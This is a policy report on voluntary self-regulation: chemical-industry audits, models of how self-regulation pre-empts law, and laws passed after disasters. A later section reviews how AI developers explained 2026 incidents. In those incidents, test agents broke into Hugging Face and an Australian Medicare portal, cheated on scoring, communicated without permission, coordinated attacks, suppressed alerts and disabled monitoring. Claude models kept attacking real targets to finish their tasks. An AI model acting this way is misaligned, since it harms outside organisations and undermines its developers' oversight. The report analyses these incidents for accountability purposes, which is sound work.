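Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that both results can be true because a company has better reasons to prevent accidents than to cut emissions. Fewer accidents mean lower insurance and legal costs. Better management can also improve safety, and workers will usually cooperate because they are the ones in danger. Cutting emissions often requires new equipment, and the law didn't regulate several of the chemicals in the database, so a company might get no return on the money it spends.

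On this account, an annual report that the chief executive has to sign could improve safety by drawing executives' attention to a problem that was already costing the company money. It would do much less to reduce pollution, because a company might understand that problem and still not want to pay to fix it.

One interpretation, which is not a finding of either study, is that a voluntary programme can remind a company of its own interests but needs penalties to make it act in other people's interests. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and kills its own employees, while routine emissions mostly drift over other people. Bhopal fits this distinction poorly, because most of the people killed lived near the plant.

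The explanation is sensible but unproven. The two studies used different instruments, and the accident result is much less certain than the pollution result. Part of the contrast may come from the methods.

### What the auditors check

The early programme was open to the criticism that nobody outside the companies checked it. The association, by then called the American Chemistry Council (ACC), overhauled it in 2002. From 2005 the ACC required members to be certified by outside auditors, at headquarters and individual plants, and to report performance figures for publication on its website (Quality Digest).

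Requiring members to get third-party certification seems to have made little difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare the change in members' emissions after the requirement with the change at other chemical plants. It found no statistically discernible effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same kind of comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on their likelihood or severity.

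Serious accidents are rare, so the accident study could have missed a modest benefit. The emissions result is harder to dismiss because plants report emissions every year.

The audit rules suggest why certification might not reduce emissions. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Management System Technical Specification* (2019) requires a company to identify its risks, set goals, train its staff, measure its performance and correct its mistakes. But the company chooses the goals and decides what to measure and how to judge the results. The specification sets no limit on emissions. An auditor can therefore certify a plant that has a well-run system for meeting undemanding targets.

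According to the American Chemistry Council's *Illustrating Progress & Performance*, the auditors read paperwork, interview employees and watch how people work, and a national accreditation board supervises the auditing firms. This makes the audits a more credible check on whether companies follow their own procedures, but it doesn't make those procedures stricter.

### The industry's own figures

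The American Chemistry Council credits Responsible Care with substantial progress. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) reports that since 2017 members have cut sulphur oxide emissions by 45%, nitrogen oxide emissions by 19% and greenhouse gas intensity by 14%. Nearly 1,200 of their plants undergo outside audits.

Emissions of hazardous air pollutants, which are closer to what the academic studies measured, rose by 2%. The ACC points out that the number of plants reporting them rose by 14%. Emissions per reporting plant therefore fell by about 11%, which is some improvement unless the added plants were mostly small. People living nearby may care more about total emissions.

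These figures don't compare members with anyone else, so they can't show what the programme contributed. The industry does compare them on safety. Chemycal, a trade news service, reports that ACC members are three times safer than chemical companies outside the association and attributes this to Responsible Care. But members are often large companies, which may have had better safety departments before they joined. The figure also conflicts with the raw data from 1988 to 2001, when members' plants had more serious accidents than other plants. Members may have improved since then, or the two comparisons may measure different things.

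Chris Jahn, the ACC's chief executive, told Chemycal that an accident at any chemical company, member or not, "gives us a black eye". This is a better argument for taking the programme seriously, because it gives the association a reason to want safer plants, but it doesn't solve the free-rider problem.

### Can a member be thrown out?

Every member of the American Chemistry Council (ACC) must take part in Responsible Care. Companies must sign the guiding principles, report their performance, pass an outside audit and follow three codes, which cover product safety, process safety and security (ACC's *Responsible Care*). They must renew their certification every three years (BSI's *Chemical Responsible Care*).

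A company that doesn't meet its audit obligations goes into what the ACC calls its "Governance process". The ACC's description of the audits doesn't specify any penalties. No expulsion under Responsible Care seems to be on the public record, although the association could have persuaded a company to leave quietly.

Twenty-one state legislators from 10 states urged the ACC to expel Albemarle, Chemtura and ICL Industrial Products, the main makers of brominated flame retardants, according to SEJ's *Legislators Urge ACC To Expel Flame Retardant Firms*. They accused the companies of unethical behaviour that broke Responsible Care's rules. The legislators could not enforce those rules, and only the ACC, which collected dues from all three companies, could expel them.

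## Does self-regulation keep new laws away?

Self-regulation can reduce the demand for a new law, but it seldom prevents one right after a major disaster. In experiments, people are somewhat less supportive of strict rules when companies promise to regulate themselves, particularly if the promise is credible and covers a whole industry. But Congress passed new laws after Three Mile Island, Bhopal and the Exxon Valdez spill even as the industries involved were setting up voluntary schemes. Voluntary action probably has more influence on what a law leaves out and on what happens after public attention fades.

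### How a voluntary step can stop a campaign

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* that an industry can discourage citizens from campaigning for a new law by giving them part of what they want. Citizens have to organise, raise money and lobby to win a law, and they will do so only if the law is worth more to them than the money and effort it takes.

Suppose a strict law would be worth 50 to citizens and winning it would cost them 30. They would campaign and end up 20 ahead. But if the industry first takes a voluntary step worth 25, the law would add only another 25, which is less than the campaign would cost. So they don't campaign, and they end up 25 ahead instead of 20.

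citizens stop if: value of the law − value of the voluntary step < cost of the campaign

In this example, citizens would have 20 left after fighting for the law, so they will stop the campaign only if the step is worth more than 20 to them. If they judge its worth correctly, they can't lose by stopping. The industry also gains if the step costs it less than the law would have.

Citizens can lose if they overestimate an industry's voluntary step. If the step is worth 5 but they believe it is worth 25, they don't campaign for the law and end up with 5 instead of 20. Had they known its real value, they would have campaigned, because the law could still add 45. Responsible Care's pollution code may have been such a step, since researchers found no sign that it cut emissions.

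Lobbying lets an industry head off a new law with a smaller voluntary step. If its lobbyists raise the cost of a successful campaign from 30 to 45, a step worth just over 5 to citizens is enough. Citizens do slightly better by accepting it than by fighting, but only because of the higher cost.

After a disaster, a strict law seems more valuable, and campaigning for it costs less because journalists are already covering the subject and legislators want to be seen to act. If the law is worth 80 and the campaign costs 10, the industry has to offer a step worth more than 70 to pre-empt the campaign, which may cost it nearly as much as the law. If the model is right, pre-emption should be hardest just after a disaster and easier in the quiet years before and after it.

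Maxwell and colleagues also studied companies' releases of toxic chemicals. They used rising membership of conservation groups as a sign that regulation was more likely, and found that companies responded by reducing their releases. This supports the first half of the theory, that companies clean up when they feel threatened by regulation. But group members may also complain to a local plant or take it to court, so the companies may have been responding to that pressure instead. The finding also doesn't show that cleaning up prevented any laws.

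A voluntary step can also postpone a law rather than prevent it. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, the economists Egorov and Harstad model how regulation, self-regulation and boycotts interact over time. They find that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. A company may be content with a delay, since a law that arrives five years late saves it five years of compliance costs.

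### Do people really want less regulation?

The model assumes that citizens ask for less regulation when an industry acts voluntarily. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested this in experiments with American voters, government officials, and environmental activists reached with help from the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group. The questions were about environmental problems and included a proposal to ban all plastic packaging for food and drinks.

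Relatively modest voluntary programmes made voters, activists and officials less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The result for officials matters most because they influence policy more directly than voters do. The result for activists is more surprising, since they might be expected to notice how little the programmes offer, but activists with limited time and money may sensibly move on to a problem where there is more left to gain.

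The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. This gives an industry a reason to recruit all its members, even if that means making the promise weak enough for the most reluctant to accept. Kolcava (2022) argues in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* that companies trying to reduce political pressure as cheaply as possible will probably make broad but shallow commitments.

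Switzerland provided a more realistic setting, because its citizens were going to vote on the Responsible Business Initiative, which would have let people sue Swiss companies in Swiss courts for harm caused abroad. In November 2018 a team led by the political scientist Thomas Bernauer surveyed more than 3,000 citizens about it (*What does the public think about corporate responsibility?*, 2019). Sixty per cent said they would vote for it and 18% against. The researchers also gave randomly chosen groups different arguments. The predicted yes vote fell to between 50% and 55% in a hypothetical scenario where companies took strong voluntary measures.

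Bernauer, Dennis Kolcava and Lukas Rudolph published a related experiment with 1,564 people, *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021). Support for state intervention again started at about 60%. Self-regulation reduced that support, but only credible initiatives reduced it by much. Bernauer worked on both studies, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

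A fall of 5 or 10 points can matter in a close vote. In November 2020, 50.7% of voters supported the initiative, but it failed because most cantons rejected it. A milder law took effect instead, with reporting duties but no new liability. We can't tell from this whether companies' voluntary measures made the difference, because support for Swiss initiatives often falls during the campaign anyway, and the government had offered the milder law as an alternative.

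### When voluntary action increases support for a law

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found nearly the opposite. They asked people whether the law should require practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs after companies had announced that they would adopt them. The announcements could increase support for a law, though the effect depended on people's politics. One possible reason is that an announcement draws attention to a problem people hadn't thought of as needing regulation.

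The two American studies may be compatible, because they asked about different kinds of law. The laws in Dana and Nadler's study would have required what the companies were already doing, so the announcement was evidence that such laws were practical. Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules that went much further than the voluntary programme, and people may have thought the programme made those rules unnecessary. If so, self-regulation makes a law that matches the industry's own practice more likely and a stricter law less likely. No experiment seems to have tested the two kinds of law side by side.

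Dana and Nadler also mention that some companies might adopt costly measures in the hope of triggering a stricter law for their rivals.

### What happens when someone exposes a weak promise

If citizens stop campaigning because they overestimate a voluntary measure, they should start again when they learn the truth. Kolcava tested something close to this with 2,112 Swiss voters in late 2019. Some read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. Others read about voluntary measures by supermarkets to reduce plastic waste, or by car importers to sell more electric cars. A third group read about the same measures and then an article accusing the companies of greenwashing, or exaggerating how green they were. The criticism of the supermarkets was that disposable paper products were no better for the environment than plastic ones.

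People who read the accusation believed it. They rated the measures' effectiveness 0.68 points lower on a seven-point scale than people who had read the neutral text. But their support for compulsory reporting or for stricter laws was not significantly different. They were 0.16 points more favourable to compulsory reporting than people who had read only about the voluntary measures, a difference that could be due to chance.

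This may be partly because support for restricting disposable products was already high and had little room to rise. The effects also differed by political leaning, which the averages don't show. The accusation tended to increase support for regulation among people on the right, who had started with less. People on the left, who are more likely to campaign for such laws, became less supportive after reading about the voluntary measures. The accusation didn't raise their support above that of the group who had read the neutral text.

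The result suggests that an industry whose self-regulation scheme has little substance risks less from exposure than the simple model implies, although one magazine-style article is a weak test of the effects of years of bad publicity. Kolcava concludes that organised petitions and campaigns are a better check on companies than broad shifts in public opinion.

Another remedy is to state in the scheme what will happen if it fails. In *Citizen preferences on private-public co-regulation in environmental governance*, Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2021) asked 1,941 Swiss citizens to repeatedly choose between two policies on pesticides or on the carbon emissions that banks and investors finance. Each policy combined voluntary action with some government involvement. People preferred policies with transparency, monitoring and a trigger for new legislation if the voluntary action failed.

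In the earlier example, such a trigger would bring in the strict law if a step turned out to be worth 5 instead of 25, and citizens would not have to spend 30 on a campaign. Getting the trigger adopted is difficult, because an industry that doubts it will keep its promises has good reason to oppose it. Kolcava and colleagues also found a drawback, which is that people held parliament somewhat less responsible for a policy's results when outside groups had helped to design it.

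### What governments did after each disaster

None of these experiments involved a disaster that had just killed people or ruined a coastline. The historical cases did, and in most of them governments introduced new laws or rules alongside the industry's self-regulation.

| Disaster | Voluntary action | New laws | Action by regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Utilities founded INPO | A 1980 act raised the maximum fine per violation from $5,000 to $100,000 | New rules on emergency plans, training and control rooms; a pause in licensing |
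| Bhopal, 1984 | American chemical firms began an emergency-planning programme in 1985 and adopted Responsible Care in 1988 | Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, 1986; Clean Air Act amendments, 1990 | Federal rules on process safety (1992) and accident prevention (1996) |
| Exxon Valdez, 1989 | Oil companies set up a joint spill-response company | Oil Pollution Act, 1990 | The Coast Guard required spill-response plans and enforced the move to double hulls |
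| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Joint well-containment company; Center for Offshore Safety | No major drilling-safety law; a 2012 act sent most of the water-pollution fines to the Gulf states | A drilling halt, a reorganised regulator and new safety rules, some of them later relaxed |
| Rana Plaza, 2013 | The Accord and the Alliance | Bangladesh amended its labour law in 2013; France required large companies to guard against abuses by suppliers in 2017 | The United States suspended Bangladesh's trade preferences |
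| Cambridge Analytica, 2018 | Facebook restricted apps' access to data and created the Oversight Board | No general federal privacy law; California passed its own in 2018 | The FTC's $5 billion penalty and 20-year order |
| 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019 | Boeing redesigned its software and reorganised its safety oversight | Aircraft certification act, 2020 | The FAA grounded the aircraft and withdrew some of Boeing's powers |

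The chemical industry's first scheme did not stop the 1986 act, which required local emergency planning and made companies report their toxic releases to a public database. Responsible Care then failed to prevent the 1990 amendments, which required federal agencies to write rules to prevent chemical accidents and created an independent board to investigate them.

Bhopal was only part of the reason for these changes. In August 1985 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than 100 people to hospital, which made it harder to argue that such accidents happened only abroad. The 1990 amendments mostly dealt with smog, acid rain and routine air pollution, and Congress would probably have passed some version of them without any chemical disaster.

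The Exxon Valdez case fits the idea that a disaster makes campaigning easier. Congress had argued about oil-spill liability for roughly 15 years without passing a comprehensive law. Less than 17 months after the tanker hit the reef, President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act, which both houses had passed unanimously. The act raised shipowners' liability, provided for a clean-up fund of up to $1 billion per spill and phased out single-hulled tankers by 2015. More spills off California and Texas in 1990 had kept pressure on Congress to act.

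After Deepwater Horizon, the House voted in July 2010 to remove the $75 million limit on an offshore operator's liability for economic losses, but the Senate never passed the bill. BP had already waived the limit and promised $20 billion, so people on the Gulf coast could be paid without Congress acting. This may be the clearest case among the disasters of voluntary action pre-empting a law. But senators from oil states also opposed unlimited liability, and smaller drilling companies warned that they wouldn't be able to buy insurance. The limit stayed in place, and an adjustment for inflation raised it to about $134 million in 2014.

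Most of the new drilling requirements therefore came from agencies, whose rules are easier to undo than laws because repealing a law requires votes in Congress. The Obama administration issued a rule on blowout preventers and well control in 2016. The Trump administration relaxed parts of it in 2019, and the Biden administration tightened some of them again in 2023.

### Why these cases can't settle the question

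Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, but we don't know what it would have passed if the oil companies had done nothing. The law might have been stricter. Companies also regulate themselves most when they feel most threatened, which is when a law is likely anyway. Self-regulation can therefore appear to cause laws even when it prevents some.

In this invented example, 100 severe disasters and 100 mild ones lead to new laws at different rates:

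| | Law followed, with self-regulation | Law followed, without self-regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Severe disasters | 48 of 80 (60%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Mild disasters | 2 of 20 (10%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| All disasters | 50 of 100 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

Self-regulation makes a law 10 percentage points less likely after both severe and mild disasters. In the totals, though, laws are more common with self-regulation than without it, because most of the self-regulation happened after severe disasters, which lead to laws more often. It is impossible to correct for severity with only seven real cases, which also differ in country, decade and type of harm.

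The choice of cases is also a problem, because famous disasters are the ones most likely to lead to laws. If an industry ended a smaller scandal with a voluntary code and legislators lost interest, few people would remember the case, though it would be a much better example of self-regulation pre-empting a law.

The absence of a law doesn't prove that self-regulation prevented one either. Several American privacy bills failed after Cambridge Analytica, and two of the main disputes were whether a federal law should override state laws and whether individuals should be able to sue. Facebook's Oversight Board, which deals with posts rather than data, had little to do with the bills' failure. Zuckerberg called for privacy legislation in 2019, but a company can support regulation in general and still oppose most bills.

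### Voluntary standards that become law

Defenders of self-regulation argue that it can prepare the way for laws. An industry knows its own technology, so it can work out which rules are practical, and the government can later make those rules compulsory for everyone. The chemical industry's 1985 programme encouraged plants to plan for emergencies with their neighbours, and a year later Congress required local committees across the country to do such planning.

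In 1991 the federal offshore drilling regulator considered requiring every company to have a safety-management system. The industry asked to try a voluntary approach first, and in 1993 the American Petroleum Institute published a standard, Recommended Practice 75. The regulator encouraged but did not require companies to follow it. In October 2010, six months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, the government made the standard compulsory by incorporating it into federal regulations.

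The government could hardly have moved so quickly if it had needed to write a standard from scratch, and many companies already knew how to follow this one. But the standard had also helped to delay a compulsory rule for 17 years, and during that time the companies that most needed a safety-management system could ignore the standard.

When a government adopts an industry's standard, its rules have the same gaps as the standard, at least at first. In 2013 the regulator added its own requirements, including the use of accredited outside auditors and the right of any offshore worker to stop work that seemed dangerous.

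## How have AI developers explained incidents caused by their systems?

AI developers have blamed misconfigured tests, outside partners and users for harm involving their systems. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also blamed their own models. Both companies published detailed reports and agreed to let outside researchers examine their records. They have been most open about incidents that injured nobody, and OpenAI still faced court action despite its openness.

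### A robotaxi and a chatbot

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise told reporters about the other driver and the collision but not about the dragging. Its staff played a video of the accident to regulators without pointing out the dragging, and a poor internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing it. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that more than 100 employees had already known about the dragging.

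After its 2018 crash in Arizona, Uber could point to the safety driver. Cruise's car had no driver when it hit a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, but Cruise could point to the driver of another car, who had hit her first. Cruise's account of that driver was true, but it left out that the Cruise car had then dragged the pedestrian. The omission did the company great damage. California suspended its driverless permits within weeks, and in 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation.

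In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot, ChatGPT, had encouraged him. OpenAI replied in court that his "misuse" of the chatbot had caused or contributed to his death. It said that its terms barred people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had been at risk long before he used it.

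A court deciding what caused his death can legitimately consider his earlier history. The argument from the terms of use is much weaker, as Facebook's appeal to its rules for app developers was. By November 2026, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over alleged harm to children and other ChatGPT users, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

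### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. (An agent is a model that can carry out a long series of actions by itself.) Hugging Face didn't know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

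The agents had been taking a test of hacking skills in an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate from the internet. OpenAI explained early on that they had acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public, and a more capable "pre-release" model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). By August OpenAI was describing the second model as a research prototype that it had never intended to release. The later description is more reassuring to customers, though it doesn't strictly contradict the earlier one.

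On 26 August OpenAI gave a much fuller explanation in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It blamed misalignment, meaning that the models had acted against their developers' intentions. The agents cheated to get better scores, kept going when a task seemed impossible, communicated without permission and took on one another's goals. OpenAI found that training had reinforced some of the cheating. It also admitted not using its normal safeguards in these tests, and estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

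OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. According to a technical report it published the same day, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was exchanging messages and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have been. On 27 June a security alert led staff to one of the hacking tests, but the people on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and staff found a serious security breach. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

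The managers who handled the July outage didn't understand the significance of the agents' messages. The warnings before the Three Mile Island accident failed in a similar way. OpenAI's two documents differ slightly on how serious this was. OpenAI concedes in the blog post that early signals "should have" led to a faster response, but says in the technical report only that they "could have".

Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), published their own account that day in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two work for METR, which tests AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of these had joined the attack. OpenAI emphasised that the agents were looking for solutions online, but the outside researchers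 thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring system. They also found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it as out of bounds and unethical.

OpenAI asked the researchers to consider whether the test itself had contributed, and it had, because many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This helps to explain why the agents looked for another way to pass, but not why OpenAI restarted the tests without finding out what the agents had been doing.

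### Anthropic changes its account

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began checking its own tests two days after OpenAI's announcement. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during the tests. Irregular, an outside company, provided the test environment. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed this to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, but said Anthropic would fix the problems as if it alone were responsible.

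Anthropic also distanced itself from OpenAI, much as oil companies had done with BP. It pointed out that it had found the incidents in its own review, that its models had used an open connection instead of breaking out, and that its newest model had stopped after identifying the target as real. Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models.

A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed the models as well as the security failure. It said the models had engaged in motivated reasoning, interpreting evidence to suit their task, and had been willing to do harm in order to finish it.

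Anthropic said in July that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. In a later assessment, the company withdrew much of this explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written. Its researchers reran parts of the incidents with stronger hints that the internet was real. The hints barely changed the behavior of one model, Claude Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The newest model had stopped its attack, but this may have been luck, since it continued in most of the reruns. Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed.

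A letter published by the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, argued that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The criticism is fair, since Anthropic called its review "proactive" but acknowledged that OpenAI's disclosure had prompted the review. Still, Anthropic corrected its account publicly and against its own interest, while Union Carbide became more certain of its sabotage theory over the years.

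### A late email to Australia

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, 83 days after the breach, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI therefore knew about the breach when it published its reports on Hugging Face, but had not yet told the Australian government.

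OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend" and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). It said it took time to notify Australia because it had been "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). Some checking was reasonable, since the company was reviewing billions of test and training runs, but it could have sent Australia a provisional warning. It had informed Hugging Face within a day of linking its agents to the attack on that company.

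OpenAI also notified the government poorly. It sent an email about a "security vulnerability" to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which made the message look like a routine report about a weakness in the government's server. The email did disclose that an OpenAI model had used the weakness to read files.

The Australian government hadn't detected the breach, and its staff didn't see OpenAI's email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the main cybersecurity officials learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese ordered an urgent review and said it would also examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

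### Can a company blame its own model?

OpenAI's agents had used the services of Modal, a cloud-computing company, before reaching Hugging Face. Modal's technology chief blamed a customer for leaving a service open to anyone on the internet and said that Modal's own platform was secure (quoted in Willison, 2026).

| Cause | Who blamed it | Weakness of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Misconfiguration | Anthropic, for the three break-ins it disclosed in July | It doesn't explain why some models continued after signs that their targets were real |
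| A partner or customer | Anthropic cited a misunderstanding with Irregular; Modal blamed a customer | Anthropic chose its partner and could have checked the connection |
| The user | OpenAI, in the Raine lawsuit | Terms of use don't keep teenagers off a chatbot |
| The model | OpenAI, for Hugging Face and Medicare; Anthropic, from late August | The company trained the model and chose the conditions of the test |

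Blaming a "rogue" model is a much weaker defence than blaming a saboteur, though it sounds like the same rogue-actor framing. A saboteur can damage even a well-run plant, whereas a model's behaviour comes largely from its training, so blaming the model leads back to the company that trained it.

Developers can also come close to running the substitution test. During the main phase of the attack on Hugging Face, Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the message board, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. Most were copies of one model, and they influenced one another, so they were not 533 independent tests. But the result rules out the idea that a single bad agent was to blame.

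Anthropic tested several models on a simulated task that had no legitimate solution. Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic warns that behaviour in a simulation may not carry over to the real world. But if the difference is real, developers can reduce the problem and are responsible for how much they reduce it.

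### Reports, outsiders and pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic departed from the older pattern by publishing technical accounts within weeks, including evidence that made them look bad. Union Carbide took more than three years to present its full sabotage theory.

The companies also invited outside investigators, though OpenAI kept considerable control. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at its offices, had more than 1,000 transcripts to study and took no payment. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, which didn't cover whether its safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and it removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The researchers said it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from cases they noted.

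The researchers had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search it. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them.

An official accident investigator such as the NTSB would have chosen its own questions. METR has since called for outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader than its agreement with OpenAI. The Anthropic agreement lasts at least eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information.

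Both companies also paused some of their work. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Nolan (2026), and OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

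A pause delays a company while its competitors keep working, so it is better evidence of concern than an apology. These pauses were partial, however, and each company decided when to resume, whereas Boeing could not make that decision when the FAA grounded the 737 MAX. OpenAI was also worried about the hacking abilities of its next model, Astra, which gave it a second reason to tighten its safeguards.

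None of these incidents was a mass-casualty disaster, which probably made candour easier. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had no bereaved families to compensate, and the victim's chief executive was sympathetic. In the Raine case, where someone had died, OpenAI blamed the user. Its behaviour in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to an accident that killed hundreds of people.

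### Rogue AI or a predictable result?

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, rejected "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" and called the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). People inside the industry had been warning for months that AI was developing too fast and threatened human society.

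OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the world and predicted that other companies' models would soon be as capable. A spokesperson later told the Associated Press that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, a defence that is also an argument for regulating every lab. Anthropic's incidents partly support the claim that other labs face the same challenge, but Anthropic found no sign that its models had coordinated with one another or tried to hide what they did.

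Critics have made mistakes too. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the main model as "released" by OpenAI, although it was an internal prototype.

The state's claim that the attack was foreseeable is fairly strong, given the warnings between May and July. Its claim that OpenAI knowingly endangered the public will be harder to prove. OpenAI can argue that the agents exploited software flaws nobody knew about, and that the managers in charge had not understood the earlier signs.

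Some of the evidence against OpenAI came from its own disclosures. The company told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. That figure counts incidents OpenAI reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta also cited OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Lawyers often advise companies to say little after an accident, and other developers may now find that advice more persuasive.

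California accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair competition, partly for misleading people about safety. It wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay up to $2,500 for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once, the penalty would be at most $200,000 per defendant, though it could count violations differently. An order to change how OpenAI develops and tests its models would matter much more. No court has yet ruled on whether the company broke the law.

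## Would an AI industry standards body resemble INPO or Responsible Care?

The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning in late 2026 would probably resemble Responsible Care more than INPO. Nuclear utilities listened to INPO because a regulator could close their reactors, an insurer could charge them more, and they might have to help pay for another company's accident. The AI companies are not known to have planned anything similar, though they had not published the details by early December.

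### From a forum to a standards authority

AI developers already have a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 to support safety research and exchange good practice. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum doesn't inspect or penalise its members.

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a much stronger body. Companies would submit their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required to release a model in the United States. Hassabis published the proposal two days before Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, so it was not a response to that incident.

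The White House was soon reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was involved in developing. According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), it stalled because a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the Trump administration. The administration had been divided for some time. It publicly resisted anything like "an FDA for AI", but fears about hacking had led it to restrict or delay access to new models twice that summer, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

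The three companies continued without the government. OpenAI confirmed in September that they were working together, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Later that month Stan, citing The Information, reported that they had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. The reports don't cover how it would enforce any of this. It does not seem to have launched by 4 December.

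### What FINRA has and the plan lacks

The companies modelled their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules for its members, examines their businesses, and can fine, suspend or expel them. Its members fund it, but federal law requires almost every firm that sells securities to the public to join.

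The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA, approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. FINRA's board must have more public members than industry members, although the Council on Foreign Relations notes concerns that the public members' conflicts of interest can shift the board's priorities over time.

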